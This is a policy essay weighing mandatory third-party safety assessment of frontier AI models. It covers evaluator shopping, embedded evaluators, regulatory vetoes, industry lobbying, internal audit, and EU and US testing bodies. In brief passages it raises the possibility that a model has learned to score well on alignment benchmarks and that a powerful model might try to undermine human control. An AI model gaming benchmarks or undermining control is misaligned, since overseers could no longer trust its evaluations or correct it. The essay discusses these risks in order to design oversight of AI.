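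A developer that chooses its own evaluator can engage in "evaluator shopping", looking for the one that will demand the least and give the most favourable verdict. To prevent this, a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly where the stakes are high. Brundage and colleagues share the concern but propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

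Random assignment is the stronger remedy, because an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing a client that can't choose it again. It requires enough qualified evaluators to draw from. The ratings also have a weakness, since an evaluator can reason well in public about tests that it ran badly.

Anthropic leaves open how the government should deal with a dangerous model, and offers legislators a set of options. In the main one, an agency would read the published documents and look for any of four failings:

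1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further covered models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The third failing is a valuable addition because a developer that gives an evaluator too little access might be blocked from releasing its next model, while under the European Code of Practice the evaluator can only complain.

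Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Legislators could make it go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second restriction, the agency could act on a danger only after the developer or the evaluator had reported it, so the developer would benefit greatly from a lenient evaluator. A legislature that adopted this restriction would have good reason to require random assignment of evaluators, though Anthropic presents it only as something agencies could do.

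### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay went further than the June framework by proposing that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei wants the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up, and he sees embedded evaluators as the way to verify that companies are slowing down.

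In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the company makes the technical case. Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while staff are already using the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. (Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this.)

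Embedded evaluators can also talk to a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that handing an auditor a million documents is as useless as handing over none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff. He dislikes embedding, though, because auditors with a desk and a badge go to the Friday drinks, make friends, and then find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might reduce the problem, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

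Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, even though it says pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An assessor that is also a major customer isn't a third party in the usual sense. METR, which takes no money from developers, began similar work at Anthropic in October.

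Amodei's precedent for embedding assessors is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Voluntary embedding is weaker than bank supervision, because a bank supervisor works for the state, has legal powers and can't be removed by the bank. Amodei's proposal would come closer to the precedent if governments made embedding compulsory, as he asks. In November he included it among five principles for legislation.

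### Whether a bad assessment should stop a release

Advocates of outside assessment disagree most about what should happen when the assessor finds a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues would rely on customers, investors, insurers and government buyers to react to a bad audit. None of their recommended next steps would give anyone the power to halt a model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay is less strict than aviation regulation. An aviation regulator certifies a new airliner before it carries passengers, whereas the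 evaluator in Anthropic's framework reviews the latest six-monthly risk report, which need not coincide with a release. Legislators could also begin with a lighter approach that includes no power to block releases.

The embedded evaluators described in his September essay have no veto either. They can publish what they find, and the company decides what to do about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in real decisions.

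By November Amodei had moved to the strictest end of the range of proposals. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now wanted government agencies, or testers they license, to examine frontier models, and the government to be able to block internal training runs as well as releases. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. On the same day OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on AI capabilities, but they named no government role or means of enforcement.

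The case for a veto is strongest when publicizing a risk would come too late to prevent harm, as with a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But a regulator with a veto has to either allow or block a model, and the evidence often supports neither decision. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report accepted the conclusion on automated research but not the argument for it. A published review can explain that in a paragraph, while a regulator would have to decide whether a bad argument for a true conclusion is grounds for blocking a product. Anthropic's fourth test would not allow a block in that case, because it requires the evaluator to find a significant risk.

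### From bias to compulsion

Even if developers' assessments of their own models are biased, it doesn't follow that the law should make them hire outsiders. Developers had the same conflict of interest in 2023 and 2024, but Amodei writes that Anthropic then favoured transparency rules because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He changed his mind because of evidence of real danger, especially the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. His case for requiring outside assessment therefore also depends on testers now knowing what to look for. That is easier to believe about hacking than about loss of control, and Anthropic concedes in its framework that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline.

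The outsider also has to be less biased than the developer and nearly as well informed. An assessor that the developer picks and pays has its own conflict of interest, so the argument depends on the remedies for evaluator shopping. An impartial assessor who sees only a model's outputs may well judge its risks less accurately than a biased employee who has watched the model in training. A law that required outside assessment without guaranteeing assessors enough access could therefore increase public confidence without improving safety.

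The case for a mandate also depends on voluntary arrangements being inadequate, which was easier to argue before the White House Accord. Supporters of a mandate can reply that a company is least likely to keep a promise that carries no penalty when a test result would badly damage it. That seems right, but the Accord is too new for this prediction to have been tested.

Some critics distrust the argument because of who is making it. When the June framework appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The framework's thresholds spare small companies, but a challenger that had just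 crossed them would face much the same compliance costs as Anthropic with far less revenue to pay for them.

Anthropic's lobbying deserves scrutiny as well as its essays. In June it opposed any federal override of state AI laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong. A bill Anthropic had drafted later leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. The argument for outside assessment can still be right, but this is a good reason to read a bill's text before relying on its sponsor's stated principles.

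A disinterested assessor could be a private firm or a government body. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility. Anthropic thinks that a government evaluation service could eventually "supplement or even substitute for" the private evaluators. Developers' conflict of interest is a reason not to let them judge themselves unsupervised, but it supports using an outside firm and using a government laboratory equally. The choice between those two depends on which can recruit people who know how to test these models and which is harder for a developer to influence.

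## The case against a mandate

Most opponents of a mandate see some value in outside assessment, but want developers to decide when to use it and how deep it should go, at least until the field has matured. They worry that giving outsiders access could make model weights easier to steal, and that evaluators could let trade secrets slip to competitors. They also worry that, with so few qualified evaluators, a developer could have to hold back a finished model while it waited for one.

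Opponents also argue that a mandate could fail even if evaluators were trustworthy, discreet and plentiful. Nobody has agreed on what evaluators should check or how, so a law might force companies to pay for tests that reassure the public without making anyone safer.

### Who wants assessment to stay voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the moderate version of the view: outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. Under this approach, developers bring in assessors when they expect to learn the most. A model far from any dangerous capability might need only a check of the company's own results, while one close to such a capability might benefit from tests the assessors design themselves. The Forum doesn't argue against legislation,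 but it recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate" and leaves that judgment to the developer.

The lobby group CCIA Europe (2024), the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice had revived mandatory third-party assessment after EU legislators explicitly rejected it. In March 2025 it was still objecting to "burdensome external risk assessments" (Euronews, 2025).

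One developer made a more detailed argument in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register. The submission has no named author, but timestamps in the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) for Microsoft's German subsidiary suggest that it came from Microsoft. The company wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment before release, without requiring it, and only when three conditions held:

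- the model poses additional risks compared with existing models;
- the developer lacks the expertise to assess those risks itself;
- the developer can find qualified assessors.

The drafters kept versions of the first and last conditions as the final Code's two exemptions from outside testing. They were right to leave out the condition about expertise, because it would have excused any company that was confident in its own staff, and overconfidence is one of the main things an outsider is supposed to catch.

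In the United States, trade associations have led the opposition. NetChoice asked the governor of Illinois to veto SB 315 or at least strike its audit clause. Jeremy Kudon, director of the advocacy group American Innovators Network, said that the audit set the law apart and that "everything else is defensible" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*). New York legislators removed a similar clause after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

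The leading developers have moved away from this position. In 2024, when a critic suggested that Anthropic should commit to strong third-party auditing, an Anthropic employee replied that nobody could currently do such an audit and that it felt like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition". Someone from METR answered that companies' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity.

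By May 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had openly endorsed the Illinois bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Anthropic's June framework would make outside review a federal requirement, and OpenAI also supports a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Anthropic employee may have been right about what anyone could do in 2024. But METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to confidential material, which suggests that lack of access was a large part of the problem.

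### Auditing without standards

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow accepted standards, but nobody has yet written any for the safety of frontier models. Amy Bos (2026), testifying for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act OPPOSITION TESTIMONY*, argued that the auditors don't exist either, and that companies would face fines of up to $3 million if they failed to get "undefined audits against non-existent standards". CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, raised the same objection to a Massachusetts bill, warning of "process for process's sake". That bill would start its audits in January 2027, only six months after they wrote.

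Even people who don't object to outside assessment agree that the science of testing models is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network, and a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may only measure its general knowledge of microbiology.

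But the compliance check that Illinois requires is narrower than Bos implies. An auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that large accounting firms already know how to audit an organisation against a stated set of controls. The firms' serious difficulty is adding expertise on frontier models, but that doesn't make the audit impossible.

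Malackowski and Malackowski accept that the law "describes a profession that does not exist", but they expect demand to create one. They cite three precedents. The Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades for grain, so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagonload. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because electrical wiring was burning down buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. And the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 built a profession of independent auditors around company accounts. (The pair founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would profit if history repeated itself.)

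These precedents support a mandate less than they appear to. The Board of Trade and Underwriters Laboratories were private institutions, and buyers and insurers had their own reasons to want the inspections. The Securities Acts did impose a legal duty, but accountants had been auditing companies for decades by then. Malackowski and Malackowski also say that people first find a way to measure a new technology, and a profession then forms around the measurement. If they are right, the lack of reliable measurements for AI is a reason to fund research on evaluations before expecting much from auditors.

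A better reply is that standards may never be written unless somebody needs them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's law, argues that regulators would have to set minimum criteria through rulemaking, and that the legal duty to be assessed has to come before that rulemaking. Illinois left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, but it did not appoint anyone to write the standards or license the auditors in the meantime.

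Other proposals would fill that gap. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

CCIA and SIIA prefer the approach of Virginia, which has ordered a study of whether independent verification is feasible. Officials there will examine whether objective metrics exist, what standards are available, and whether the state could license verifiers. These are sensible questions, and Illinois would have a better law if it had asked them. But a state can study them during a phase-in period. Without an audit date, companies have little reason to help produce the standards they say are missing.

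The industry may also write standards without waiting for a law. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokers' self-regulator. The comparison somewhat weakens the case for voluntary standards, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join the Authority.

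### When an audit misleads

Bos also warned that audits could become "theater", giving an appearance of accountability when auditors can't assess compliance. Her example was a clause in the bill that banned deploying models posing an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. The bill did not specify whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe was reasonable, so an auditor could not tell whether a company had complied.

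A mandate risks creating false assurance, which has already occurred without any law. After METR ran early tests on GPT-4 and Claude, some people took it for an official auditor of the companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's correction that the tests were "informal pilots" and that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" either model. If a few informal tests could create that impression, an annual audit required by the state would create a stronger one.

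The Frontier Model Forum is candid about the limits of each method that an outsider can use:

| Method | What the assessor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Replication** | Reruns the developer's tests | Costs a lot of time and computing power, and a model's answers vary from run to run |
| **Methodology review** | Judges whether the tests measure the right thing | Can't catch mistakes made while running the tests |
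| **Holistic review** | Follows the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion | Relies on documents, which may describe safeguards as designed and not as they work |
| **Open-ended assessment** | Applies the assessor's own methods | Varies in quality with the assessor |
| **Adversarial testing** | Tries to break the safeguards | Can miss attacks that people discover only after release |

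An auditor who used only one of these methods could do honest work and still miss a serious problem. Illinois has added to this danger by limiting the audit to compliance, which makes the audit feasible without settled standards but also easier to misread. A company could truthfully announce that it had passed its independent safety audit even if the auditor had never tested a model.

The remedy for false reassurance is to publish what the assessor checked and how. METR's reviews state the weaknesses in a company's argument as well as the verdict, so they are much harder to mistake for proof of safety than a certificate would be. Keeping assessment voluntary would not remove the problem, because a developer that rates its own risks as "very low" also reassures the public, with less scrutiny behind the claim.

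### What insiders know

The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". Someone who has followed a model through training is more likely to know whether a strange result comes from the model or from a broken test. An outsider with a few weeks of access may spend much of that time learning what the staff already know.

This is a good argument for keeping internal testing, but none of the proposed mandates would abolish it; they would add outside testing. The Forum itself acknowledges that outsiders who rerun a company's tests often find "subtle but important issues", such as programming errors, biased scoring, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a question.

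Opponents have a stronger argument when they point to the staff time a mandate would take. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an earlier submission that also appears to be Microsoft's, argued that reporting every six months regardless of risk would divert safety engineers and researchers into writing redundant documents. It also objected to giving evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request.

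The companies covered by these rules can afford more staff, but new staff need time to understand a particular model. If the same few engineers have to test a new model and explain it to auditors at the same time, they may test it less well. Legislators could reduce this conflict by allowing audits between releases, as Illinois does, though the auditor would then have less chance of stopping a bad release.

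### Rules that freeze poor methods

Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a legislature that writes today's methods into law may force companies to keep using them after better ones appear. The second draft, for example, would have had companies commit a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. According to the same submission on that draft, a company that automated its tests could then have found more problems in fewer hours and still missed its target. The submission on the third draft objected to qualifications for evaluators such as a PhD, which could exclude a talented hacker who never went to graduate school.

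These complaints are fair, but they apply more to badly drafted rules than to mandates in general. A law can require an outsider to assess, for example, whether a model's safeguards withstand a determined attack, without prescribing the method. The final Code mostly does this, but this lets developers argue about how much access is "adequate".

Two of the objections are also hard to reconcile. NetChoice objects that Illinois has not defined a method for audits, while the submissions on the Code warn against defining methods too early. A legislator who accepted both could not write any mandate until the science stopped changing, which may never happen. It would make more sense to let an agency or a professional body set the standards and revise them often.

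### The burden on smaller developers

Trade associations argue that compliance costs are hardest on companies with the least money. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, Bos (2026) predicted that investors would discount frontier AI companies in Illinois because of the unknown costs, and that researchers and start-ups would go elsewhere. Reed quotes some critics who suspect that the leading companies like the law because it is harder on competitors with less money.

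The Illinois audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that Bos doesn't mention in either document. Most start-ups will never reach it. The argument is stronger for a company that has just crossed the threshold. If an audit cost $5 million, it would equal 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Legislators could ease the burden on such companies by phasing in the duties as a company grows, or by scaling the audit to the danger of its models.

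interface, a European think tank, argues that a mandate would actually help smaller developers. Large companies can hire their own biologists and security experts, while small ones depend on outsiders. If the law guarantees demand for assessors, more people will enter the business and prices should fall. This is plausible over several years. At first, though, a mandate would probably raise prices, because the largest companies would all be hiring from the same small pool of experts.

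### Claims too vague to verify

One objection comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wants more outside scrutiny. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is "putting the cart before the horse". Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Cotra's argument is about loss of control. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to turn out true or false, and she says companies make no such claims about this risk in any structured or standard form. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on the benchmarks. Even an estimate for the next few months is shaky, because AI might suddenly start improving itself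 much faster.

Cotra therefore thinks the field most needs new evidence. She wants companies to produce and publish much more of it, and outside investigators to help by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. She also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in a company's success could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Her example is METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The report described METR's methods but did not include its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

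Opponents of a mandate can use only part of Cotra's argument. She supports outside evaluators and expects that the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. Her argument counts against a law that requires an auditor to certify that a company is adequately managing the risk of loss of control, but not against one that gives investigators access and lets them publish what they find. It is also less persuasive for cyberattacks, where an evaluator can run a model on a test network and see whether it breaks in.

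Checking vague claims may also lead companies to make better ones. Anthropic's February claim about automated research was not standardised, but METR still showed that the survey behind it was too weak to support it. A company that expects such a review has a reason to collect better evidence next time.

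## Internal and government testing under a regulator

A government that accepts that developers have a conflict of interest can still let them test their own models rather than make them hire a private assessor. Under this arrangement, the developer's testing staff do not answer to the people who build or sell the models. A public authority sets the requirements, inspects the records, repeats some of the tests, and can order the company to change or withdraw a model.

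No country has set up this whole arrangement for frontier AI. Developers have internal reviewers, such as Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, and several governments test models, but mostly without legal powers. The best evidence on how the arrangement would work therefore comes from banking, aviation and product safety.

### Internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed plan for the company's half. An internal audit function is a department that checks whether a company's controls work. It reports to the board so that it does not depend on the executives whose work it examines. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. Professional standards entitle the auditors to access any records, systems and staff they need. Listed companies, banks and public bodies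 have had such departments for decades.

Internal auditors check the testers' work, including whether they tried hard enough and whether anybody acted on the results. Without such auditors, a company with excellent testers could still have nobody in a position to tell the board that the chief executive had ignored the testers.

The EU's Code of Practice already has signatories make someone responsible for giving the board this assurance, but lets them choose whom. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which an internal auditor could work:

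| Level | What the auditor checks | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and safeguards hold under attack | Quickly, as people find new attacks | High; can delay a release |
| **System** | Access controls, monitoring, protection of the weights, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium; ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills |
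| **Governance** | Who approves a release, what the board hears, whether the company follows its own policies | Slowest | Low; mostly interviews and documents |

Auditors who work at only one level can miss a lot. A model-level audit doesn't show whether a thief could copy the weights. A system-level audit can establish whether the company would notice someone bypassing the safeguards, but not how often people succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest and probably the easiest to pass with good paperwork. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, when attackers exploited a known flaw that it had failed to patch. A developer that set up an audit department only to satisfy a regulator would be tempted to do only governance audits.

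Audits are also hard to time. Other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. Auditing everything quarterly would take engineers away from safety work. The plan is therefore to audit governance annually and the riskiest areas more often, to follow incidents with quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and to monitor things like access logs automatically.

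The clearest advantage of internal auditors is security, because they work on the company's own protected systems and sensitive material doesn't have to leave. Their main weakness is credibility with outsiders. Staffing is also a problem, because the people who best understand the safeguards often designed them. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before such people audit their old work.

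On balance they favour "co-sourcing", in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in outside specialists for particular audits and can keep the most sensitive material for employees. Even this plan for internal audit includes some outside help, but unlike under a mandate, the company decides when to use it.

All of this assumes a board willing to overrule management. Reporting to the board achieves little if the founder controls it, and Gomez and colleagues note an earlier warning about preserving independence in founder-led AI companies. They had no established audit function at a frontier developer to study, so their ratings of cost and disruption are judgments informed by auditing standards and other industries.

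The White House Accord similarly asks for an internal team and a board committee at each company. But it gives no public authority the job of inspecting them, so a weak internal team could go unnoticed for years.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest in setting up government testing. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

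Article 93 then allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the maximum penalty in Illinois.

The Commission could not enforce these powers until 2 August 2026, so there is almost no record of their use. An episode from that spring suggests one of their limits. The Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking ability. According to PPC Land (2026), which cites reporting by CNBC, Anthropic replied that it needed permission from the US government, which was generally against sharing the model with other governments. The Commission confirmed an agreement on 1 June, after several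 meetings. The threat of a fine might have made Anthropic act faster, but it would not have changed the US government's position.

The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so a model that only the developer's staff use may not be covered. The Act does not require the AI Office to examine or approve a model before release.

The AI Office also seeks outside help with its testing. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical support in evaluating risks, including biological weapons and loss of control. Private evaluators may therefore do much of the testing under a public regulator too, but the regulator would choose and pay them.

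### Testing by consent in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute has far more experience testing frontier models than the AI Office, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Developers can refuse access, though they have reasons to grant it, such as free expert testing and good relations with a government.

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on developers' consent. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* says CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

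Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public had never seen. CAISI has better access than most private evaluators, even though it has no power to compel developers to provide it.

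Keeping the agency going has been harder. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the agency's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the agency had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader, and the White House had asked agency officials to report informally to a White House office.

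It had also stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the agency to pause its public reports while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the agency resume publishing. He argues that its work helps private researchers and points to its findings of serious security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

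Moving the agency closer to the president may have some benefits. ABC News reports that some people expect it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that a White House official mentioned coordination problems. But an agency that has lost two directors in a year and can't publish its results is in a poor position to contradict a developer or the president.

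### The June 2026 order

The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It sets up a separate review of models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of tests for those abilities.
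2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

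Every step that involves the developer is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) says that mandatory clearance before release would probably need legislation, except for companies that sell to the federal government. The scheme also covers only cyber capabilities, not whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist human control.

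An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump refused to sign a version in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the possibility that the 30 days will run out before the government finishes testing or agrees with the developer on a fix. The developer can apparently then go ahead legally. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies can do the work, because CISA has lost a third of its staff and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

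The White House finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, its testing metrics or its start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the document by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government may have good reasons to classify the tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). He is right to separate the two, because publishing a test could help a developer train its model to pass, whereas publishing the procedure would let outsiders judge whether the government treats companies equally.

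Equal treatment became a practical worry on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported its Mythos and Fable models or gave any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented and says the licence requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department withdrew the controls after working with Anthropic on a national security review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

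The American government therefore has a way to pressure a developer, but it is a blunt one. The letter applied to a single company, and the department issued it before the new testing process could have started. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The Brennan Center reports that this raised questions about the motive, though the administration's allies denied any connection. Before the letter, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

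Only one of these bodies can legally compel a developer to hand over a model for testing:

| Body | How it gets access | Can it compel access? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office and Commission** | By request, backed by fines | Yes, since August 2026, for models under the AI Act | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | By agreement | No | No |
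| **US CAISI (now CAISSI)** | By agreement | No | No |
| **US review under the June order** | The developer volunteers | No | No |
| **US Commerce Department, through export controls** | Not a testing scheme | No, though a company that wants a licence has reason to cooperate | It can restrict exports and foreigners' access |

### Self-certification in the AI Act

The EU already combines company testing with public supervision for most of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under the AI Act's "internal control" procedure, the company checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the law. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database, without needing an outsider's approval. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products,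 such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

National authorities supervise companies and can demand the documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can also order a company to fix a system or take it off the market. According to the Act's preamble, legislators restricted the role of outside certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because the certifiers still had limited experience with AI. Opponents of a mandate for frontier models make much the same argument.

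Nobody knows yet how well self-certification works for AI, because EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. The EU has relied on it for decades, though, for products such as household electrical goods and most toys. When the European Commission proposed stricter enforcement in 2017, it reported that 58% of inspected electronics and 32% of inspected toys failed requirements on safety or consumer information. Inspectors tend to pick suspicious products, so the rate across all products was surely lower, and some failures were only bad labelling. But many companies had evidently declared that they complied when they did not.

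One problem with self-certification for consumer goods is that authorities can inspect only a tiny share of those on sale. A frontier AI regulator would oversee only a handful of developers and could inspect them all. Self-certification is therefore more promising for frontier models than for consumer goods, provided that the inspectors understand what they are inspecting.

### Examiners inside banks

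The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, solves the problem of rare inspections by keeping teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff. Most of what they learn stays confidential. If they find a weakness, they can direct the bank to fix it, and the agency can follow up with formal orders and fines.

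Some evidence suggests that this attention makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that ranked lower only because their district had bigger banks. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had more stable earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

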